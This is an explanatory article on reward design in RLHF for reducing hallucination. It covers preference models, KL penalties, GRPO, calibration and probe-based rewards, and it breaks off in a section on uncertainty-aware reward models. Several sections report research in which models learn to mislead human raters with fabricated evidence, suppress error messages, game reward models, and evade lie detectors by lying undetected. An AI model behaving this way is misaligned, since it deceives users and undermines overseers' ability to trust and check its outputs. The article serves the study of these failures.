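# Reward design against hallucination in RLHF, and the statistical distributions it uses

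## How RLHF rewards answers, and why the usual reward favours guessing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before RLHF, developers train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. During RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developers then adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. In much recent research, a program that checks answers against a known solution replaces the human judges.

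RLHF makes any behaviour that scores highly more common. If an invented answer scores better on average than "I don't know", the model will learn to invent answers. Reward design against hallucination tries to change the scoring so that inventing an answer no longer has this advantage. It uses statistical distributions because the score depends on noisy human judgements and on whether a particular answer is right, which nobody knows in advance.

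### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its example is a widely used chatbot that gave three different birthdays for the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, all wrong. Plausibility matters because a specific date in the right format looks like knowledge, so it can mislead readers in a way that a garbled sentence would not.

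A working definition of a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported claim stated as fact. The definition includes unsupported claims because a model can also be unfaithful to a text that the user has supplied. If a summary of a news article adds a politician's age that the article never mentions, the summary is unfaithful even if the age is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a related pair of terms from earlier taxonomies. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones contradict the training data or external reality.

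The difference matters when building a reward because a rater with the source article open can check a summary line by line, but to check a claim about the world, the rater must already know the fact or look it up. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by using questions with one short correct answer and counting every wrong answer as a hallucination. This is convenient, but it treats an arithmetic mistake the same as an invented citation.

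### From human comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote good answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. For another 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

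From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model: a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the human choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each labeler perceives the quality of an answer as its score plus some random error, and picks whichever answer seems better. The formula follows if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. P(A preferred to B) is then the probability that A's score plus its error is higher than B's score plus its error.

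Suppose the model cannot answer a question, and the reward model gives 1.5 to a confident invented answer and 0.5 to "I don't know". The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula predicts that labelers will prefer the invention 1/1.37, or 73%, of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each choice. Here, that is 0.31 if a labeler picked the invention and 1.31 if the labeler picked "I don't know". If labelers split 90 to 10 for the invention, the gap would settle near 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9.

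Real comparisons contain a lot of noise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same gap in quality, that rate would mean each labeler picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6.

The formula has no term for truth. The reward model learns which answers labelers chose, so it learns to reward accuracy only as far as accuracy affected their choices. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The score for "I don't know" therefore depends on the comparisons, and it is low if labelers rarely saw that answer or rarely liked it.

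### Training the policy, and the KL penalty

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts and receives the reward model's score for each. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also subtracted a charge for drifting away from the supervised model with which training began:

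reward = r(answer) − β × ln( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. With the team's setting of β = 0.02, the penalty reduces the reward for an answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start by 0.02 × 2.3, or about 0.05 points.

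The KL penalty exists because reward models are imperfect. A policy that optimises hard enough will find text that scores well without being good, and the penalty keeps it near ordinary language, where the reward model is more reliable. Human ratings of the trained models were best with the penalty's coefficient, β, at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with it at 0 or 2.

A penalty that small does little to counter a consistent preference in the reward. In theory, the policy that maximises the formula above multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With β at 0.02, a gap of 0.1 in favour of the confident answer multiplies its odds by exp(5), or about 148. Real training runs stop well before that optimum, but a mild preference for confident answers among labelers can still make the model strongly favour them.

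### Checkable rewards and GRPO

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 drops the reward model. Instead, researchers use questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Checkable rewards suit experiments on hallucination because the experimenter knows whether each training answer was right, wrong or an abstention, and can assign a separate reward to each outcome. With a reward model, nobody can be sure whether the policy became more honest or merely found a style that the reward model scores highly. Checking answers also costs less than paying labelers. However, biographies and medical advice have no answer key, so results from maths or trivia questions may not carry over to the long answers that people actually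 ask for.

The usual training algorithm in these experiments is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO does without one: it samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Each answer i receives an "advantage":

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

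Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model produces eight answers to a hard question, of which one is right, five are wrong, and two amount to "I don't know". Under a plain correctness reward, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, while the wrong answers and the abstentions each get about −0.38, so training discourages an honest abstention as much as a fabrication. If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question, not even that it should have abstained.

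### Calibration

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs to estimate its chance of being right. Let q be the true probability that its answer to a question is correct, and let c be the probability it reports. The model is calibrated if c and q agree over many questions, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Language models are often well calibrated before reinforcement learning. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. The probabilities the model gave to its options closely matched how often they were correct before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. The initial calibration comes from next-word prediction, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could reduce its training loss by rescaling them. Reinforcement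 learning on a reward has no such built-in correction.

A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the preprint, published in *Nature*. Users who ignore the stated confidence would be no better off.

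### Why guessing pays

The central argument of both papers is about scoring. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A guess that is right with probability q then has an expected score of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

and an abstention scores 0. Guessing wins whenever q is above zero. With q = 0.1, a model that guesses on 1,000 such questions expects 100 points and makes 900 false statements. A model that admits ignorance on all of them makes no false statements and scores nothing. Even a random birthday, with odds of 1 in 365, beats a blank.

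The formal proof by Kalai and colleagues mainly generalises the argument to a test-taker with any beliefs about which answers the grader will accept. The set of plausible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one that is not an abstention, so some answer must have a positive chance of being right, and giving it beats abstaining. The result depends on the grader treating "I don't know" as a failure. The argument doesn't apply where "I don't know" is the listed correct answer, as it is on a few tests, such as those with questions built to catch a model that jumps to a prejudiced conclusion. A penalty for wrong answers, which some national exams have long used, can also make abstaining the better choice.

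Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to see how common the 1-or-0 rule is, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. By their reading of its rubric, an admission of ignorance could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Language-model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

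The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it twice each. In the second run, they told each model in the prompt that only correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
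| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it makes well over three times as many false statements as GPT-5-mini. (OpenAI's 2025 blog post gave somewhat different figures but the same ordering, with GPT-5-mini 22% right and 26% wrong, and o4-mini 24% right and 75% wrong.) When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from leaving questions blank, not from a lack of knowledge. The two GPT-5-mini rows also give a rough value of q for the questions it had left blank. Guessing on a further 61.7% of the test added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, a success rate of about 9%, so the case of q = 0.1 is close to what a real model faces.

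The same rule makes developers reluctant to adopt fixes. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one on four frontier models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. For GPT-5, errors on SimpleQA fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a team that chooses between versions by headline accuracy would reject the version that abstains.

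Kalai and colleagues write mainly about evaluations. Their experiments compare finished models and prompts, and they did not train a model to test the claim. In their account, evaluations affect training indirectly, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms that raise benchmark scores. With a checkable reward, the effect is direct, because the algorithm maximises the 1-or-0 score itself.

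*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small open models on maths questions under a range of rewards and compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was overconfident after training with a reward for correctness alone, but well calibrated after training with either of two rewards that also scored its stated confidence. The other models and datasets showed a similar trend, except for one model-dataset pairing where the researchers believe badly formatted answers distorted the result. The study measured stated confidence, not willingness to abstain, but its results are in the direction the incentive argument predicts.

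### Human raters and the InstructGPT result

Human raters do not follow a 1-or-0 rule, so they can prefer an honest "I don't know". But they can also do worse than the rule, which at least gives no points for a wrong answer. Raters who cannot verify a claim, and who find a specific answer more helpful than an admission of ignorance, reward a false answer as much as a true one. In the example above, the confident answer scored 1.5 and the abstention 0.5. If raters cannot tell right from wrong, those scores stay the same at every value of q, including zero.

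Direct evidence on what raters do in this position is limited, but the trained models behave as one would expect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares two publicly available preference-trained models with their versions from just before that training. When asked to state their confidence, the earlier versions gave a range of values, while the preference-trained ones gave mostly values near the top of the scale. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that the conventional process of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often leads models to state more false facts, and identified contributing factors in both steps.

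The instructions that labelers receive affect which answers RLHF rewards. The InstructGPT researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness during training, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. They also told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When the model was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its response was that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

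InstructGPT's record on hallucination is mixed, though people often quote only the favourable half. Ouyang and colleagues report that on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. That difference combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. OpenAI separated the two in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, which put hallucination at 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (The post does not explain why the last figure is lower than the paper's.) On these numbers, imitating the labelers' demonstrations removed most of the unfaithful claims, and training on their preferences brought some of them back.

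The order was different for claims about the world. TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, and higher scores are better. The same table gives 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.413 for InstructGPT, so the whole gain came from reinforcement learning. Some of the measured truthfulness came from saying less. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, a 6-billion-parameter version trained with PPO gave true responses 93% of the time, but only 19% of its responses were both true and informative.

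## Training the reward model to notice invented claims

RLHF can only penalise an invented claim if the comparison data mark it as worse, and raters often can't tell that a claim is invented. Suppose a rater values a correct detail at 1 point and a false one at −3, and assumes that nine in ten specific-sounding details are correct. Each unchecked detail then adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points to an answer, whether or not the model made it up. The reward model learns to award those 0.6 points, which trains the policy to add details.

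### What raters cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when raters see only part of a situation. In their model, a rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the options by their expected value under that belief, with the same random error as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent value of a behaviour (what a rater would expect after seeing the observation) instead of its true value.

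The gap between the two is the rater's error. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's behaviour, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

If neither the policy with the highest apparent value nor the policy with the highest true value is best on both measures, the first looks better than the second but is worse. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ "deceptive inflation", in which the policy looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. They call a lower E⁻ "overjustification", in which the policy gives up true value to stop raters from underestimating it. Their theorem states that at least one of the two must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same observation.

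The main example is an assistant that installs software while raters see only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, and a rater who sees no error cannot tell whether the installation failed silently or never started. If the rater thinks suppression is unlikely, RLHF teaches the assistant to suppress errors. In a second example, success produces no message by default, and suspicious raters push the assistant to produce long logs that they don't want to read. In text, inventing a citation is like suppressing an error, and padding an answer with needless references to reassure a doubtful rater would be like producing those long logs.

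The theorem describes the best possible policy after unlimited feedback, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary training run. In theory, a developer who knew exactly what raters believe after each observation could sometimes work out the true values. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases and reached the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the log example, a successful installation looks the same with or without suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can distinguish the two. Nobody has an exact model of real raters' beliefs, which also differ from one rater to the next.

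### Do models learn to mislead raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using either a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments or one built from general chat preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

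| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but readers found the evidence it made up after training more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and the reader cited those statistics in a comment as a reason to agree.

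This experiment now looks too weak to prove that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, though people often cite it as proof. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only the first few hundred of the passage's tokens (word fragments), out of about 5,000 on average. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, against the general reward model, giving both the full passage and using prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

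The correction is also incomplete. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not explain all of the misleading behaviour. The original team, in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, defended withholding the passage from the reward model as a way to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

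Hallucination is most relevant when the policy does not know the answer and the reward model cannot check it, because the reward model can then reward only persuasiveness. The experiment is reasonable evidence of what happens under those conditions, but poor evidence of how often they occur in normal training. In a control run by Wen and colleagues, rewarding actual correctness improved the model's accuracy, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

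### Showing the reward model the facts

The obvious fix is to give the reward model the information it lacks. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, did this for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They first changed the labels by asking crowdworkers to choose which of two answers contained fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two tied. OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first when it collected training data for InstructGPT. Ten thousand comparisons cost $3,000.

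The reward model still missed hallucinations, partly because it started from the same network as the policy and shared its weakness at interpreting images. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model five human-written captions of each image, both when training it and when using it to score answers. If the policy described a taco restaurant's sign as American fast food, the reward model could compare that claim with a caption that mentioned tacos. The researchers also penalised wrong choices on questions with a known answer, as well as longer answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

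On Sun and colleagues' own benchmark of 96 image questions, which penalises hallucination, the trained model improved on earlier systems by 60%. The comparison is between whole systems, so the gain includes the effect of better fine-tuning data as well as the captions. Their published examples are mixed. Asked about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, the trained model replied that the picture showed only a parked motorcycle. Asked where another photo was taken, it named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer, but their reference answer supports only "an airport in Houston, Texas". Captions help expose claims that contradict them, but are much less useful against plausible details they don't mention.

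A preference between two whole answers also doesn't show which phrase was wrong. In the same year, Gunjal, Yin and Bas at the data-labelling company Scale AI released M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 image descriptions in which ten annotators labelled each stretch of text as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis" (subjective comment that the image neither confirms nor refutes). Their paper, *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), describes reward models trained on these labels to estimate, at the end of each sentence or labelled segment, whether it contained a hallucination. Rather than use them for reinforcement learning, they sampled 64 descriptions from the model InstructBLIP and kept the one with the best average score per sentence. This cut InstructBLIP's hallucination rate by 55% in human evaluation. Training the model directly to make accurate segments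 more likely and inaccurate ones less likely cut it by 41%.

A first reward model had only two classes, and it gave very high scores to sentences about the vibrancy of urban life, since nobody can prove such a sentence false. Selecting by that score favours less descriptive text, and any reward that counts only errors has the same weakness. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by making the "analysis" label a third class.

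Gunjal and colleagues note that other researchers had already trained reward models on errors marked within text, and M-HalDetect extended this approach to image descriptions. Automatic tools have since taken over some of the labelling. In the 2026 experiment with probes described below, for example, a language model with web search checks the claims. The section on long answers describes rewards that split an answer into claims and check each one against sources.

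### Removing the bonus for stated confidence

Reward models also favour answers that express high confidence, a bias that is easier to isolate. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which compared models before and after preference training, also tested reward models directly by attaching random confidence scores to answers from a standard test set, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

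PPO-M, the first of two fixes in the paper, retrains the reward model without new human labels. For each human comparison, it makes high-confidence and low-confidence copies of both the chosen and the rejected answer. The new training loss pushes the reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher for the chosen answer and the low-confidence copy higher for the rejected one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It strips the confidence statement from the answer, obtains a score r̂ for what remains, and computes

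reward = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and Δ is a running average of recent scores. Suppose Δ is 0.4. An answer with r̂ = 1.0 earns 1.48 with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 0.52 with a confidence of 0.1. For a below-average answer with r̂ = −0.2, the same two statements earn −0.68 and 0.28, so modesty now pays.

The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answering without step-by-step reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Ranking is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

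| Test and training | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, standard PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA, standard PPO | 0.425 | 0.54 | 46.5% |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-M | 0.399 | 0.58 | 47.0% |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-C | 0.349 | 0.49 | 44.6% |

Calibration error fell, but ranking hardly moved. The models mostly learned to state lower confidence for right and wrong answers alike, and they remained poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. That would be little help to someone who wanted the model to abstain below a certain confidence. Another comparison does support the diagnosis. Asking for confidence scores during training but keeping the original reward model raised calibration error on CommonsenseQA to 0.222 and lowered ranking to 0.51.

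PPO-C's reward is linear in s, so a policy that fully optimised it would report a confidence of only 0 or 1, never an intermediate value such as 0.7. PPO-M and PPO-C also both use the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, so a convincing fabrication still earns extra reward for high confidence. Much of the later work on confidence instead uses questions with answer keys, including the 2026 comparison of confidence rewards described in the first section. PPO-M and PPO-C remain relevant where no answer key exists.

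### Reward models that distrust unfamiliar claims

A reward model is itself a language model with limited knowledge, yet it must score claims about people who don't appear in its training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what determines these scores. They hypothesized that a network cannot learn the right output for each unfamiliar training example, so it learns a single blind guess that suits them all on average, and later gives that guess for other unfamiliar inputs.

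They tested this on reward models that judged answers to trivia and multiple-choice questions. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model's scores for new unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, whether or not those answers were true. The scores drifted towards 0 when all the unfamiliar examples were wrong answers.

The two errors have different consequences. If the reward model underrates a true but obscure fact, the policy leaves it out. If it overrates a false one, the policy learns to write more like it. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted reward models that guess low, which they call conservative. (Another way to get caution is to subtract points where several reward models disagree, which the next section covers.)

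To build the reward model, the researchers sampled biographies and plot summaries from Llama 2, the same model from which they would train it. They labelled these texts with FActScore, which automatically splits a text into claims and checks each against retrieved documents. Each true claim added 2 points and each false one subtracted 3, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Llama 2 makes many mistakes when it writes about unfamiliar people, so the examples that are unfamiliar to the reward model mostly have low scores. For comparison, the researchers built a standard reward model from texts by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 has learned facts that Llama 2 has not, so its texts can pair unfamiliar claims with high scores.

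The share of true facts in biographies was 47% after supervised fine-tuning, 53% after RLHF with the standard reward model and 64% after RLHF with the conservative one. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. RLHF with the conservative reward model produced about as many true facts as with the standard one and far fewer false ones, so the higher share did not come simply from writing less. On obscure subjects, however, the output became vague. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's output described the television show *Sam and Friends* as the story of a small yellow dog. After RLHF with the conservative reward model, it described the show as "a series of short films featuring puppets".

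These results come from one small model, trained separately for each kind of text, and FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final grades. Kang and colleagues needed a reward model because FActScore was too slow and expensive to run on every answer during reinforcement learning. That expense is still a reason to look for substitutes, as is the principle that a policy should be judged by a network that shares its knowledge. The method in the next part relies on both.

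### Reading the reward from the model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can carry information about whether a claim is true even when the model's written output does not. A probe is a small classifier that reads this information from the activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as the reward for training Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

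The team at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, had Gemma answer questions that call for long factual replies. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web search. The team used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate the probability that a claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy must decide in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem, and their output becomes the reward. The researchers multiply this reward by scores for legibility and for staying on topic, so that gibberish that scores well on a probe earns little.

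They report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, and it matters where the reduction comes from:

- Ten points came from the policy itself, which made fewer false claims even without the probes.
- Thirteen points came from retracting or correcting claims that a probe had flagged.
- Thirty-five points came from placing those corrections into the answer as the model was writing it, after which the rest of the answer contained fewer errors.

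The trained model would keep only the first ten points of the reduction if it ran on its own. The other 48 require the probes to run alongside it, and the full reduction also depends on sampling 32 candidate corrections and keeping the best. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Much of the reduction therefore comes from the monitoring system, and reinforcement learning adds to it.

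Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model reduced errors simply by making fewer claims. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. With corrections inserted along the way, the number dropped to 59.1. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the grades, so any blind spots it has would affect both.

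Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also worked better than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. With 256 candidates, selection by probe beat selection by written grade by nearly 15 percentage points.

### Honesty or evasion

The usual objection to this approach is that training against a detector may teach the policy to fool it, and the developer would then lose both the detector and the improvement. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this happens. They wrote 65,000 scenarios in which a system prompt contains an awkward fact and a user asks about it, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. They trained a detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 and used it to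 label comparisons. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a detected lie −1.

In the experiment, once the detector's hit rate fell below roughly 70–75%, policies trained with GRPO learned which lies escape it and lied in over 85% of their answers. With a hit rate of 95%, one trained policy lied in only 8% of cases. For a policy that lies without regard to the detector, lying beats telling the truth only when the hit rate is below one third, because such a policy expects 2 × (1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points if the detector catches a share p of all lies.

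Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of compared answers and never lets it try new ones, kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic hit rates, presumably because the policy had few chances to discover which wording works. With GRPO, the rate depended on the KL penalty. At a hit rate of about 70% and a coefficient β below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies, but with a stronger penalty deception fell towards zero. At the weakest penalties, the answers collapsed into a template that opened with a note about responding with caution and then cited "initial reports".

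These lies contradict facts available to the model. A model that invents a birthday usually doesn't know the correct date, so a hallucination detector has to detect ignorance, which may be harder or easier to disguise. The KL penalty is also less useful against hallucination. It kept the policies in this experiment close to a mostly honest starting model, but a policy kept close to a model that already makes things up would tend to do the same.

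Detectors can also fail before any policy trains against them. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had caught a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. The probe was trained on yes-or-no replies about whether the model was a helpful AI. Prasad and colleagues used a probe trained on labelled factual claims, and it separated true claims from false ones well on unseen examples (0.94 on the ranking measure above). This suggests that a probe needs examples of the error it is supposed to find, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

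Prasad and colleagues defend their method partly by pointing out that they run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy cannot scramble the activations that the probes read. This prevents one kind of evasion, but the policy could still find wording that the probes wrongly score as a good correction. Cundy and Gleave also read their detector from the original model's activations, yet saw widespread evasion. Stronger support comes from Gemini, which graded the answers without using the probes. Its grades for the policy's corrections kept improving through most of the 360 training steps, which would not have happened if the policy were merely fooling the probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer optimisation could change the outcome, and no experiment has yet optimised against a hallucination probe as hard as Cundy and Gleave did against their lie detector.

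Evasion is at least visible to someone who looks for it. In one of the runs that ended in deception, almost all of the policy's answers scored just below the detector's threshold, but many still scored far above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitoring out of training and using it only to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

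## Treating the reward as a distribution instead of a single number

An ordinary reward model may give an answer 1.3 points whether it trained on thousands of similar answers or none, so the score doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Kang and colleagues reduced the risk of rewarding unfamiliar claims too highly by choosing training data that made the reward model err toward low scores on them. A more general approach is to have the reward model return a probability distribution over the score. The mean is the best estimate of the answer's quality, the spread indicates how far off that estimate may be, and training gives less credit to answers with a large spread.

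The spread in a reward distribution can come from epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more comparisons reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the judgements, such as disagreement between raters, and more comparisons don't remove it. Invented claims could produce either kind, because a fabricated biography of an obscure person may resemble nothing in the training data, and raters who can't check a claim may disagree about it. However, researchers mostly built these methods to counter reward hacking in general, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good.

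### Estimating the spread

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and measure the spread as the standard deviation of their scores. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, models that agree on every comparison can still give different scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a term to the training loss that centres the scores of each compared pair on zero.

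Researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On ordinary test comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about summaries that one of them had picked as best, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. When a single reward model chose among many sampled summaries, its choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from separate runs raised it to 90%.

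Separate pretraining runs take a lot of compute. A Bayesian reward model gets a spread of rewards from one network by keeping a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The Laplace approximation makes this a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, which is narrowest where a small change would most worsen the fit to the comparisons. In *Bayesian reward models for LLM alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied it through Laplace-LoRA, which restricts the calculation to a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. They used the resulting uncertainty to reduce reward hacking when selecting the best of several sampled answers. They did not report reinforcement learning results in the abstract.

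*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, includes a simpler version that treats only the last layer as uncertain. If the network represents an answer by a list of numbers z, then

standard deviation of the score = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

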